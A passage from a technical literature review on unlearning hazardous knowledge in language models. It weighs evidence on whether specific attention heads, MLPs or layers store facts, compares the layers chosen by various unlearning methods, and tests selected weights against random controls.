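The evidence about refusal heads also lends little support to Tian and Zhou's claim about knowledge. A model can make much the same decision when it refuses requests on many subjects, so a few heads plausibly have a large influence on that decision. Answering WMDP-Bio questions takes many separate facts, which could be spread much more widely.

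### Relay against storage

Even when removing a head makes a model forget a fact, the fact may be stored elsewhere. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They describe three steps:

1. The early MLPs add information about the subject, Beats Music, to the residual stream at its last token.
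2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last token of the sentence.
3. Heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the right attribute, "Apple", and carry it to the last token.

To test the first step in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues cancelled the output of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers at the subject's last token. They then measured what share of the top-scoring words for that token's vector were related to the subject. Cancelling early MLP layers cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers cut it by less than 30%. To test the third step, they stopped the prompt's last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, which lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Someone who saw only this last result might conclude that the attention heads stored the fact.

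Some heads appear to store facts as well as relay them. When an attention layer extracted the answer, the weights of at least one head linked the subject to that answer in 30.2% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 39.3% for GPT-J. Geva and colleagues inferred these links by translating the weights into vocabulary words, which is only an approximation.

But the stored links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, an eighth of the total. Relaying also seems to be spread across several heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some heads respond to the subject, others to the relation and others to both, and that the model adds up their contributions to reach an answer. *InversionView* (2024) found that different heads sometimes move different attributes of the same subject.

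Unlearning by blocking a head that relays a fact leaves the fact stored in the model, and fine-tuning may open another route to it. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025), which unlearns facts by shifting a model's attention, acknowledges that the method may not eliminate all internal traces of them. Intervening on the MLPs that look up facts would be closer to the storage that Geva and colleagues describe.

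### Compensation after removal

Removing a head can also have too little effect because other components compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual sentences. In the examples they examined closely, one later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer than usual. This happened without retraining because the later layer responded immediately to the altered residual stream.

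Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the score, or logit, that the model gives the correct next word with the change in the head's own direct contribution to that score:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that this compensation is usually incomplete and varies greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeds the loss, and the model predicts better without the head.

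Part of the compensation, possibly 30%, comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. Xie and colleagues and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro set head outputs to zero, which can distort this rescaling more than replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text.

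A small effect from removing a head doesn't prove that the head is unimportant, because backup heads may compensate for its loss. Compensation could also narrow the measured gap between selected and random heads, because it would hide more of the effect of removing a selected head than of removing a random one, which often contributes little. Removing a group of heads at once helps if the group includes the backups. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculate their scores after every pruning step, partly because a backup may become important only once the original component is gone. ALMPU scores heads only once, so it could miss heads that would take over during relearning.

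### Heads and hazardous knowledge in 2025 and 2026

Recent unlearning methods that act on attention have used the WMDP benchmark, but they don't show whether particular heads carry the knowledge. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, raise the temperature of the softmax inside attention, which spreads each head's attention more evenly over earlier tokens. They then train the model to imitate this smoothed version of itself on the forget set. They don't mention selecting heads in their summary of the method.

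*Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (2026) distinguishes between heads by how far back they attend on average. Local heads handle nearby tokens, while global heads bring in information from distant ones. The method uses this division to weaken the attention paths that lead to an unwanted answer while preserving local attention. However, the division does not measure how much a head contributes to hazardous knowledge.

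Tian and Zhou's ablation appears to be the only study from 2025 or 2026 on heads and hazardous knowledge that includes a random-head control. Soteria and the work on vision-language models also compare against random heads, but they measure harmful answers and refusals, which can change without the model losing any knowledge.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. Tian and Zhou could remove ALMPU's selected heads from the original Zephyr-7B, without any unlearning, and measure its accuracy on WMDP-Bio and MMLU, then repeat this with many random sets containing the same number of heads from each layer. If removing the selected heads lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy much more than removing random ones, while MMLU accuracy stayed about the same, that would show the model depends on those heads for hazardous biology in particular. Relearning tests on the pruned models would show whether other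 components could take over.

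## Which layers to change: early, middle or late

Most unlearning methods choose whole layers, not single heads, and several teams have compared layers at different depths. Their results are relevant to ALMPU because its highest-scoring heads cluster in layers 5 to 9 of Zephyr-7B. Most of these teams also got their best results from early layers, but they disagree about which ones. One team did much better with layers in the second half of the model.

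### Disturbing activations at one layer

Li and colleagues chose layer 7 for RMU by searching through the model, and later work has often kept it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses layer 7 for every method it compares and, like Li and colleagues, updates only the last matrix of each MLP in layers 5, 6 and 7. Its stated reason for updating so few weights is to save memory, not that those weights hold the knowledge.

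In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found that RMU works less well at middle and later layers. They also proposed a variant, Adaptive RMU, that works at most layers.

The variant changes only $c$, which sets the length of RMU's target vector and is normally fixed. Adaptive RMU, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) uses as a baseline, scales the target to the size of the original activations:

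$$c = \beta\, \lVert M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2$$

The residual stream usually grows in norm with depth because every layer adds to it. A target of fixed length $c$ that is ten times as long as the activations at an early layer may be no longer than those at a late layer, so it disturbs the late activations much less. The fixed $c$ may therefore be the main reason RMU works better at early layers.

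Tian and Zhou cite Dang and colleagues to support their finding about layers 5 to 9. The cited work supports only the narrower claim that RMU in its usual form works better when applied early. It doesn't show that harmful knowledge is processed in those layers, let alone in particular heads. Rescaling the target fixed RMU's failure at later layers, which should not have been possible if RMU failed there because the relevant processing happened elsewhere.

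Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, also disturbed activations, but without changing any weights. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, match a recognisable subject. Wang and colleagues looked for features that responded to WMDP's cybersecurity texts and added them to the residual stream while the model answered questions:

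$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The team tested layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers, using the top 10, 50 and 100 features at each. The drop in accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was largest at layer 3 and shrank with depth.

This comparison measured only accuracy on the hazardous questions, so it cannot distinguish forgetting from general damage. A disturbance at layer 3 passes through more than 20 further layers and could harm almost any ability. Wang and colleagues warn that steering with such features makes models worse at other tasks. Adding random features at each layer would show how much of the drop is unrelated to cybersecurity. The residual stream also grows with depth, so if $\alpha$ was the same at all six layers, the added vector was smaller relative to the stream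 at the deeper ones.

Wang and colleagues then compared several methods that do change weights, including RMU and one of their own. All of these methods trained MLP weights in layers 1 to 3, so the results do not show whether the best layer for steering is also the best layer to train.

### Training the weights of early layers

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained only the first six of OLMo-7B's 32 layers. The work was an entry in a public unlearning contest whose organisers had fine-tuned the model to memorise invented stories, invented people's personal details and some real documents. Contestants had to remove part of this material.

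To choose the layers, Agrawal and Huang used causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a question it answers correctly, and record its activations.
2. Add noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one activation restored to its recorded value, and measure how far the right answer recovers.

On 125 questions about personal details, restoring the activations of layers 0 to 5 brought back the right answer. Agrawal and Huang then trained the model to raise its loss on the forget set while keeping its loss on the retain set low, and increased the weight on the retain set whenever its loss rose. The table gives their results on the public data after eight passes. Recitation is the overlap between the model's continuation of a text and the original, and knowledge is the share of questions answered exactly. The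 model's MMLU score before unlearning was 0.51.

| Weights trained | Forget set, recitation | Forget set, knowledge | Retain set, knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0 | 0 | 0.341 | 0.391 |
| Layers 0–5, MLPs and attention | 0.237 | 0.147 | 0.946 | 0.410 |
| Layers 0–5, attention only | 0.542 | 0.614 | 0.958 | 0.472 |
| Layers 0–5, MLPs only | 0.467 | 0.292 | 0.839 | 0.477 |

Training every layer erased the forget set but also most of the knowledge in the retain set. Training only six layers removed most of the forget set and kept nearly all of the retain set. However, eight passes were more than necessary when training every layer, and stopping earlier might have preserved more of the retain set. Agrawal and Huang also didn't train any other group of six layers, so the benefit could come from changing fewer layers, whichever they are.

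Changing only six layers did little to protect general ability either, as the MMLU score fell almost as far as it did with all layers. In the final contest entry, which used about twice as much data, the score fell from 0.509 to 0.275, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Agrawal and Huang suspect that their method overfitted the larger dataset.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, made a fuller comparison of layers. Their method, KUDA, also starts with causal tracing, but it restores the output of the MLP or of the attention block separately. The causal effect of component $m$ in layer $\ell$ is the average rise in the probability of the right answer:

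$$\text{CE}_m^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P_{\text{restored}}(m,\ell) - P_{\text{corrupted}}\bigr]$$

KUDA then trains the last MLP matrix in each of four consecutive layers. Its loss turns the activations on forget texts away from their original direction, and a projection removes the parts of each update that would most affect retain texts. On Zephyr-7B, KUDA trained layers 6 to 9. Accuracy fell from 63.8% to 29.9% on WMDP-Bio, but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU. RMU's results in the same test were similar, at 29.2% on WMDP-Bio and 56.9% on MMLU.

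Fang and colleagues replaced layers 6 to 9 with five other groups, probably in Zephyr-7B too, and show the results in a graph. Two of the groups tested the role of the components. Causal effects through MLPs were strong in layers 3 to 9, and effects through attention were strong in layers 14 to 20. Training the layers with strong MLP effects gave a much better balance between forgetting and retained ability. The other three groups tested depth, with four layers each:

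- Layers 3 to 6 had the highest MLP effects of all, but training them failed to remove the knowledge and badly damaged the model's general ability.
- Layers 12 to 15 also failed to remove the knowledge.
- Layers 21 to 24 failed in the same way.

KUDA got good results with groups within layers 4 to 9, which are nearly the same layers where ALMPU's scores are high. This is the best outside support for ALMPU's choice of layers, because KUDA scores layers in a different way. But KUDA trains MLPs, and its scores measure the effects of MLPs, so the match is not evidence about the attention heads in those layers.

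The poor result for layers 3 to 6 also shows that a high causal effect is not enough to identify good layers to change. Hase and colleagues had found the same for editing single facts. Fang and colleagues therefore started their search at the middle of the ten highest-scoring layers and moved deeper. They based this rule on which layers worked, so the success of layers 6 to 9 is not an independent test of it.

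Fang and colleagues picked layers 14 to 20 for their attention effects but trained only MLP weights there, so the poor result doesn't show that changing attention in those layers would fail. These layers are also deeper than the ones with strong MLP effects, and depth alone could explain the difference in results.

### Better results from later layers

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their method, FOM-UL, scores each layer by how strongly the forget loss responds to its weights, relative to the retain loss:

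$$\text{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \rVert_2 + \varepsilon}$$

Like Pochinkov and Schoots's ratio for neurons, this score is lower for components that matter for every kind of text. FOM-UL trains the highest-scoring layers and adds more layers if the model hasn't unlearned enough. Training raises the loss on the forget set, moves the model's predictions on that set away from its original ones, and lowers the loss on the retain set.

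The comparison of layers used Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and questions from TOFU, a benchmark built on invented facts. All scores measure overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 10. Lower scores are better for recitation and knowledge of the forget set, and higher scores are better for retained knowledge.

| Layers trained | Number | Recitation | Forget-set knowledge | Retained knowledge |
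|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| One late layer | 1 | 2.35 | 2.50 | 2.85 |
| Two late layers | 2 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.89 |
| Middle to late | 4 | 1.42 | 1.45 | 2.91 |
| Mostly middle to late | 8 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 2.90 |
| Early, middle and late | 12 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 2.80 |
| Early only | 4 | 4.80 | 4.70 | 2.05 |
| Chosen automatically | varies | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.90 |

Changing four middle-to-late layers removed most of the forget set without reducing retained knowledge. Changing four early layers removed little of it and cut retained knowledge by 29%, the largest loss in the table. Both groups have four layers, so the number of layers cannot explain the difference. But the middle-to-late layers also had high sensitivity scores, and Ranjan and colleagues tested neither low-scoring late layers nor high-scoring early ones, so the difference could come from depth, the score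 or both.

Ranjan and colleagues define the groups only by example. The early group is layers such as 1 to 4. The middle-to-late group is layers such as those 60%, 70% and 85% of the way up, plus the last. In a 16-layer model, the middle-to-late group would be roughly layers 10, 11, 14 and 15.

The figures themselves are also open to doubt. The untouched Llama model has exactly the same four scores on TOFU as on a set of news articles, the Harry Potter books and a privacy benchmark. Separate measurements on such different texts would almost certainly differ. The name of the forget data, "TOFU-World Facts", is puzzling too, because Fang and colleagues describe World Facts as the part of TOFU that tests general knowledge a model should keep.

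### MLPs and attention in the same layers

Two of these teams also compared components within a layer, which is closer to comparing individual heads. Agrawal and Huang found that training only the MLPs in the first six layers cut forget-set knowledge to 0.292, while training only the attention in those layers left it at 0.614. MMLU was almost the same under both methods. They conclude that the MLPs matter more for recalling the facts.

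However, part of the difference may be that the MLP run changed the model more. A typical transformer layer has about twice as many weights in its MLP as in its attention block, so the MLP run had more weights to change. Knowledge on the retain set also fell further in the MLP run, to 0.839, compared with 0.958 in the attention run.

Neither run removed every trace of the forget set. In the contest's membership test, an attacker tries to tell which texts the model was trained on. The attacker was still correct about 99% of the time after either run. Training both components together lowered this to 78%.

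To test attention, Fang and colleagues trained the matrices that compute the heads' value vectors alongside KUDA's usual MLP updates in the same layers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and weights trained | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, none | 63.8 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, MLPs | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, MLPs and attention | 41.4 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 59.6 | 63.3 |
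| Llama-3.1-8B, MLPs | 29.2 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLPs and attention | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 74.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MLPs | 28.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, MLPs and attention | 27.5 | 45.8 |

Adding attention lowered MMLU accuracy by between 9 and 24 points, but accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by only about a point in two models and rose in Zephyr-7B. Fang and colleagues suggest that training met its target by changing what the heads gather from the context, without changing what the MLPs store.

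These results are a reason to be cautious about unlearning through attention weights, but they don't refute ALMPU, whose lasting changes are in the MLPs. Attention could be a poor place to erase knowledge but still a useful place to simulate an attack. Both experiments changed attention throughout whole layers rather than in individual heads, so they would have missed a few important heads among many unimportant ones.

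### Why the results differ

The table sets the comparisons side by side. None of them includes layers chosen at random.

| Study | Model (layers) | What changed | Best layers | Compared with | Groups of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B (32) | Activations at one layer, through MLP weights | 7 | Third layer to last | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it (26) | Activations at one layer, directly | 3 | 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 | Yes |
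| Agrawal and Huang | OLMo-7B (32) | MLP and attention weights | 0–5 | All layers | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Probably Zephyr-7B (32) | MLP weights | 6–9 | 3–6, 12–15, 21–24 | Yes |
| Ranjan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B (16) | Weights in selected layers | About 10–15 | 1–4 | Yes |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each method acts on the model. RMU, KUDA and feature steering disturb the activations at some layer, which then causes errors in the layers above. A disturbance near the top has few layers left to affect. FOM-UL trains directly on the model's output, which the last layers influence most directly. Training one late layer achieved about three-quarters of the full method's reduction in recitation. A single layer next to the output is unlikely to have stored three-quarters of the facts, so the training more likely suppressed the answers than removed the facts.

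This explanation doesn't account for Agrawal and Huang's results. They also trained on the output, but changing early layers made their model forget most of the material, whereas in FOM-UL's comparison it made the model forget little.

The type of knowledge explains less. Agrawal and Huang used invented facts, as did Ranjan and colleagues, but the two teams disagree with each other more than with anyone who studied hazardous knowledge. Fang and colleagues also ran causal tracing on general facts, the Harry Potter books and BBC news, and each time the MLPs with strong effects were mostly in early layers.

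The conflict also remains after adjusting for model depth. Layers 1 to 4 of a 16-layer model correspond roughly to layers 2 to 8 of a 32-layer one. That range overlaps both the layers Agrawal and Huang trained and the layers that worked for KUDA.

But "early" may be too broad a category. In the KUDA comparison, changing layers 6 to 9 gave the best result, while changing layers 3 to 6 failed much like FOM-UL's early group, with weak forgetting and a large loss of general ability. Fang and colleagues suggest that the first few layers handle basic features that every task needs. If so, the best place for MLP updates may be just above those layers, a region that Ranjan and colleagues did not test separately. Wang and colleagues' result at layer 3 could fit this explanation if general damage caused much of the drop in accuracy, but they did not measure that.

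None of these comparisons tested whether the knowledge returns after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could change the ranking, as it did in ALMPU's ablation, where late layers had the highest UE of the three bands before fine-tuning and the lowest afterwards. Fang et al. and Ranjan et al. tried other attacks, such as adversarial prompts, but only on models in which they had changed their preferred layers.

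Training only a few layers might help against one of those attacks, quantisation, wherever the layers are. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to save memory, which can undo small changes. Ranjan and colleagues found that 5.6% of the weights FOM-UL had updated moved far enough for the change to survive rounding to 4 bits, compared with 0.7% for gradient ascent on the whole model. Larger changes to fewer weights would have this advantage in any small group of layers.

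A random control would take little compute here, because a 32-layer model has only 29 blocks of four consecutive layers. A team could test them all instead of drawing a sample. By Fang and colleagues' timings, KUDA takes about 18 minutes per run on Zephyr-7B once the layers are fixed, so all 29 runs would take about nine hours. The results would show whether layers 6 to 9 work unusually well or whether many other blocks work about as well. Each block would need its own tuning, since Dang and colleagues' work suggests that a setting suited to one depth can fail at another.

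### From layers to heads

Even a perfect comparison of layers could not show whether a few heads process most of the hazardous knowledge, because each layer of Zephyr-7B contains 32 heads and an MLP. Many different arrangements of important heads would give the same layer-level result.

A peak in layers 5 to 9 is compatible with both Tian and Zhou's claim about heads and its opposite. Suppose that layer 7 does all the processing, shared equally among its 32 heads and its MLP. The layer would stand out, but choosing heads within it would bring no benefit. If eight heads in eight different layers did nearly all the processing instead, no layer would stand out, even though choosing heads would matter. Only an experiment that holds the layer fixed and varies the heads inside it could tell whether the claim is right.

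A method can work by changing a layer other than the one where the knowledge is, because a change at one layer alters the input to every later layer. RMU's success at layer 7 therefore doesn't rule out that heads in much later layers normally retrieve the facts. Retrieval in those later layers would also fit Tian and Zhou's logit-lens results.

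## Updating selected weights against updating equally many random weights

Tian and Zhou did not report how many heads they selected, so their random sets may have been larger or smaller than the selected one. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared selected and random sets of equal size, but of MLP weights rather than heads. Training random weights worked about as well as training weights chosen by three existing methods, and often better. Two other teams report gains over random selection, but they trained and tested their models differently.

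### Three ways to choose value vectors

Lee and colleagues selected value vectors, which are the rows of an MLP's last matrix. The MLP's output is a weighted sum of these vectors:

$$M^\ell = \sum_i m_i^\ell\, v_i^\ell$$

The coefficient $m_i^\ell$ depends on the input, while the value vector $v_i^\ell$ is the same for every input. If MLPs store facts, as many researchers think, the value vectors are the most likely place to find them. Each MLP in Zephyr-7B has 14,336 value vectors.

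The simplest of the three methods, Activations, scores a value vector by the size of its contribution, $|m_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert$, averaged over the forget set. Like ALMPU's score, it does not use the retain set.

The other two methods, MemFlex and WAGLE, use the gradient of the loss, which *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the most common criterion for choosing weights. MemFlex replaces the right answers with random ones and computes each vector's gradient on the forget set and on the retain set. It selects a vector if the forget gradient is large and the two gradients point in sufficiently different directions. WAGLE scores each individual weight $\theta_j$ by

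$$\theta_j\, g^f_j - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g^r_j\, g^f_j$$

where $g^f$ and $g^r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. The first term estimates, apart from its sign, how much deleting the weight would change the forget loss. The second lowers the score if a change that raises the forget loss would also raise the retain loss.

*WAGLE* (2024) had already included random selection as a baseline. Lee and colleagues objected mainly that earlier work assumed, but had not established, that training the weights identified as holding the knowledge makes unlearning more effective. They also criticised that work for often judging unlearning at a single point in the process.

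### Measuring the whole trade-off

As unlearning continues, a model usually forgets more of the forget set and also loses more of its other knowledge. Suppose one method removes 60% of the forget set and keeps 90% of the rest, while another removes 90% and keeps 60%. The second method may be no worse at protecting other knowledge, because the first might have reached the same result with more training.

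Lee and colleagues therefore measured a curve based on extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete exactly from the shortest beginning that lets it do so. If a model must be given the first 4 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the other 16, its extraction strength is 0.8. Forget strength is 1 minus the average extraction strength on the forget set, and retain strength is the average extraction strength on the retain set.

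They trained each model until it had forgotten almost everything, then blended its weights $\theta_u$ with the original weights $\theta_o$:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives a series of models with more and more unlearning. The AUES is the area under the curve of retain strength plotted against forget strength for these models. If the original model recited both sets perfectly, a method that lost one unit of retention for every unit of forgetting would score 0.5, and a method with no side effects would score 1.

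The second measure, MU95, is the model's forget quality when damage has reduced its general usefulness to 95% of the original level. Forget quality, taken from the TOFU benchmark, measures how closely a model resembles one that never saw the forget set. Values closer to zero are better.

Tian and Zhou's ablation tables do not allow a comparison between updating selected weights and updating equally many random weights, because they have only one unlearned model per row and no measure of retained ability.

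### Random vectors against the three methods

The experiment used TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, with 10% as the forget set. Lee and colleagues applied NPO to the top 10% of value vectors as ranked by each method, and to three random draws of the same size. The table gives the average and standard deviation for the random draws.

| Vectors trained | Llama 3.1-8B, AUES | Llama 3.1-8B, MU95 | OLMo2-7B, AUES | OLMo2-7B, MU95 |
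|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 ± 0.005 | −14.87 ± 0.33 | 0.582 ± 0.001 | −14.13 ± 0.22 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors have the best value in every column. On Llama, WAGLE and Activations trail them in AUES by about the variation between random draws, so those three are best treated as equal. On OLMo, all three methods trail by at least 0.04, far more than that variation. The results cover only two models and one dataset, so they support the claim that the methods bring no advantage more strongly than the claim that random selection is better.

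None of the choices produced good unlearning. Forget quality is a p-value, and the negative figures are presumably its logarithm, so even −14 would mean a statistical test could easily distinguish the unlearned model from one that never saw the forget set. The AUES values on Llama are also close to 0.5.

To reach nearly complete forgetting, Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00006 for random vectors, but only 0.00001 for those chosen by Activations or WAGLE. Smaller steps were enough, so the selected vectors probably have more influence on the forget set. They seem to have just as much influence on the retain set, so updating them gives no better trade-off than updating random vectors. ALMPU's sensitivity scores for attention heads could have the same limitation.

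### Three follow-ups and a caveat

Lee and colleagues had to adapt two of the methods to score value vectors, and they acknowledge that the adapted versions may not reflect the original designs. WAGLE was designed to score individual weights, and MemFlex to score the additions that LoRA trains. For WAGLE, Lee and colleagues averaged the scores of all the weights in a vector, so high and low scores can cancel out.

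They ran three follow-ups on Llama to check whether such choices had decided the result:

| Change to the experiment | Random, AUES | WAGLE, AUES | Random, MU95 | WAGLE, MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of vectors | 0.521 | 0.526 | −14.34 | −16.82 |
| RMU in place of NPO | 0.493 | 0.498 | −18.95 | −19.15 |
| 80% of individual weights | 0.536 | 0.532 | −11.40 | −13.54 |

WAGLE is slightly ahead on AUES in two of the three follow-ups, but behind on MU95 in all three. The third follow-up restores WAGLE's original procedure, which answers the objection about averaging. However, it is a weak test of selection because a random 80% of the weights includes, on average, 80% of those that WAGLE chose.

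The RMU result is the closest to ALMPU, which also builds on RMU, but it is weak evidence because RMU had so little effect that the choice of weights was unlikely to matter much. At 95% of the original usefulness, forget quality had improved only from −20.37 to about −19 under either selection. Lee and colleagues applied RMU at layer 21 with a target of fixed length, and Dang and colleagues' work suggests that RMU performs poorly in that setting.

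None of these experiments changed the attention weights. They also cannot show whether better scores would have helped. Lee and colleagues studied that question by planting knowledge in vectors they had chosen.

### A gain from gradient ratios and noise

Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, report better results from selected weights in tests that include hazardous knowledge. They score each weight by dividing the size of its forget gradient by the size of its retain gradient, much as Ranjan and colleagues scored layers. The full method, GRIN, also adds random noise to the selected weights before training them. They argue that unlearning starts slowly because a trained model has small gradients, and that noise helps overcome this.

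The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percent on MMLU and on WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. Grad-Diff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

| Weights trained | NPO, WMDP-Cyber | NPO, MMLU | Grad-Diff, WMDP-Cyber | Grad-Diff, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 58.5 | 45.0 | 58.5 |
| All | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.2 | 58.0 |
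| Random | 34.0 | 58.0 | 26.1 | 57.7 |
| WAGLE | 27.4 | 56.2 | 27.4 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ratio | 28.0 | 57.0 | 26.1 | 58.2 |
| Gradient ratio and noise (GRIN) | 26.0 | 57.7 | 25.2 | 58.0 |

With NPO, updating random weights led to clearly less forgetting than updating any selected set, but it also preserved more general ability, so this is a single-point comparison of the kind Lee and colleagues warn about. Updating random weights gave 34.0% on WMDP-Cyber and 58.0% on MMLU, which is exactly on a straight line between the scores of the untouched model and those of GRIN. The real trade-off may not be linear, but these figures do not show that it was worse for random weights, which may only have needed more training.

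With Grad-Diff, updating random weights matched updating weights chosen by gradient ratio on WMDP-Cyber and scored half a point lower on MMLU. It did better than WAGLE on both benchmarks. GRIN scored the same as training every weight, so selection brought no gain there either.

The comparison with GRIN also changes both the choice of weights and the use of noise, because Anjarlekar and Pombra did not add noise to random weights. Noise helped even without selection. When all weights were trained with NPO, adding noise lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 28.2% to 27.5% and raised the MMLU score from 57.1% to 57.4%. Anjarlekar and Pombra also searched over shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the weights, but did not say whether the random set was the same size as the selected one.

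On TOFU, the advantage depended on how much the model had to forget. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that contained the key facts after it was trained to decline questions about some of the authors.

| Authors to forget | Random, forget set | Gradient ratio, forget set | Random, retain set | Gradient ratio, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 86.6 | 93.3 |
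| 5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 91.5 | 89.8 |
| 1% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |

Selecting weights by GRIN's gradient ratio retained much more ability than random selection only when the model had to forget 10% of the authors. Anjarlekar and Pombra averaged three runs of each experiment but don't report the spread between runs. In the 5% experiment, GRIN and random selection have identical values on all ten measures of retained ability, which suggests a copying error.

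The weights with high ratios were spread fairly evenly over the layers, with a larger share in the MLPs than in attention. Therefore, even if the gain is real, it does not support the claim that a few components do most of the processing.

### An early comparison on image classifiers

In *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation*, Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared sensitive and random weights in image classifiers. Their Top-K method adds noise to the weights with the largest gradients, and Random-k adds it to a random 5% of weights. Both then fine-tune the model on the images to be retained.

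In ResNet18, Top-K changed 45 weights and Random-k changed about 558,000. When a fifth of the training images had to be forgotten, accuracy on those images fell to 75.5% with Top-K and 77.8% with Random-k. Accuracy on the remaining images was 97.1% with Top-K and 99.0% with Random-k. When only 5% had to be forgotten, Random-k had the lower accuracy on both groups of images.

Zuo and colleagues conclude that Top-K unlearns best, but lower accuracy on the forgotten images is not necessarily better. A model retrained without those images still classified about 85% of them correctly, because they resemble the images it was trained on. Both methods scored well below that. The fine-tuning may also explain much of the effect, but Zuo and colleagues did not test fine-tuning the whole model without noise.

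### Looking facts up and writing them out

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for choosing components. They argue that most selection methods pick the wrong ones. Causal tracing and attribution patching score a component by its effect on the model's output, so they call these methods output tracing. Such methods tend to favour components that extract a fact from the residual stream and turn it into an answer. Changing those components leaves the fact in the stream, where a question in another format may still retrieve it. Guo and colleagues instead changed the MLPs that look the fact up and add it to the stream.

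They found these MLPs by hand in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer. The accuracy of the probes rose steeply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, and they took the MLPs in that range. For CounterFact, a collection of varied facts, they worked backwards in two steps:

1. Find the heads and MLPs that directly affect the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. These extract the fact.
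2. Find the MLPs that affect the answer by way of those components. These look the fact up.

Guo and colleagues used an unusually broad set of controls. They also trained random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model. The lookup, output-tracing and random sets had matching numbers of weights.

In one experiment, the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives accuracy in percent. The multiple-choice questions test the same facts in a format that the unlearning did not use.

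| Components trained | Forget set | Forget set, multiple choice | Retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Unlearning with the components chosen by attribution patching looks perfect in the original format, but the model still picks the right sport in three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs instead makes the unlearning carry over to multiple choice much better.

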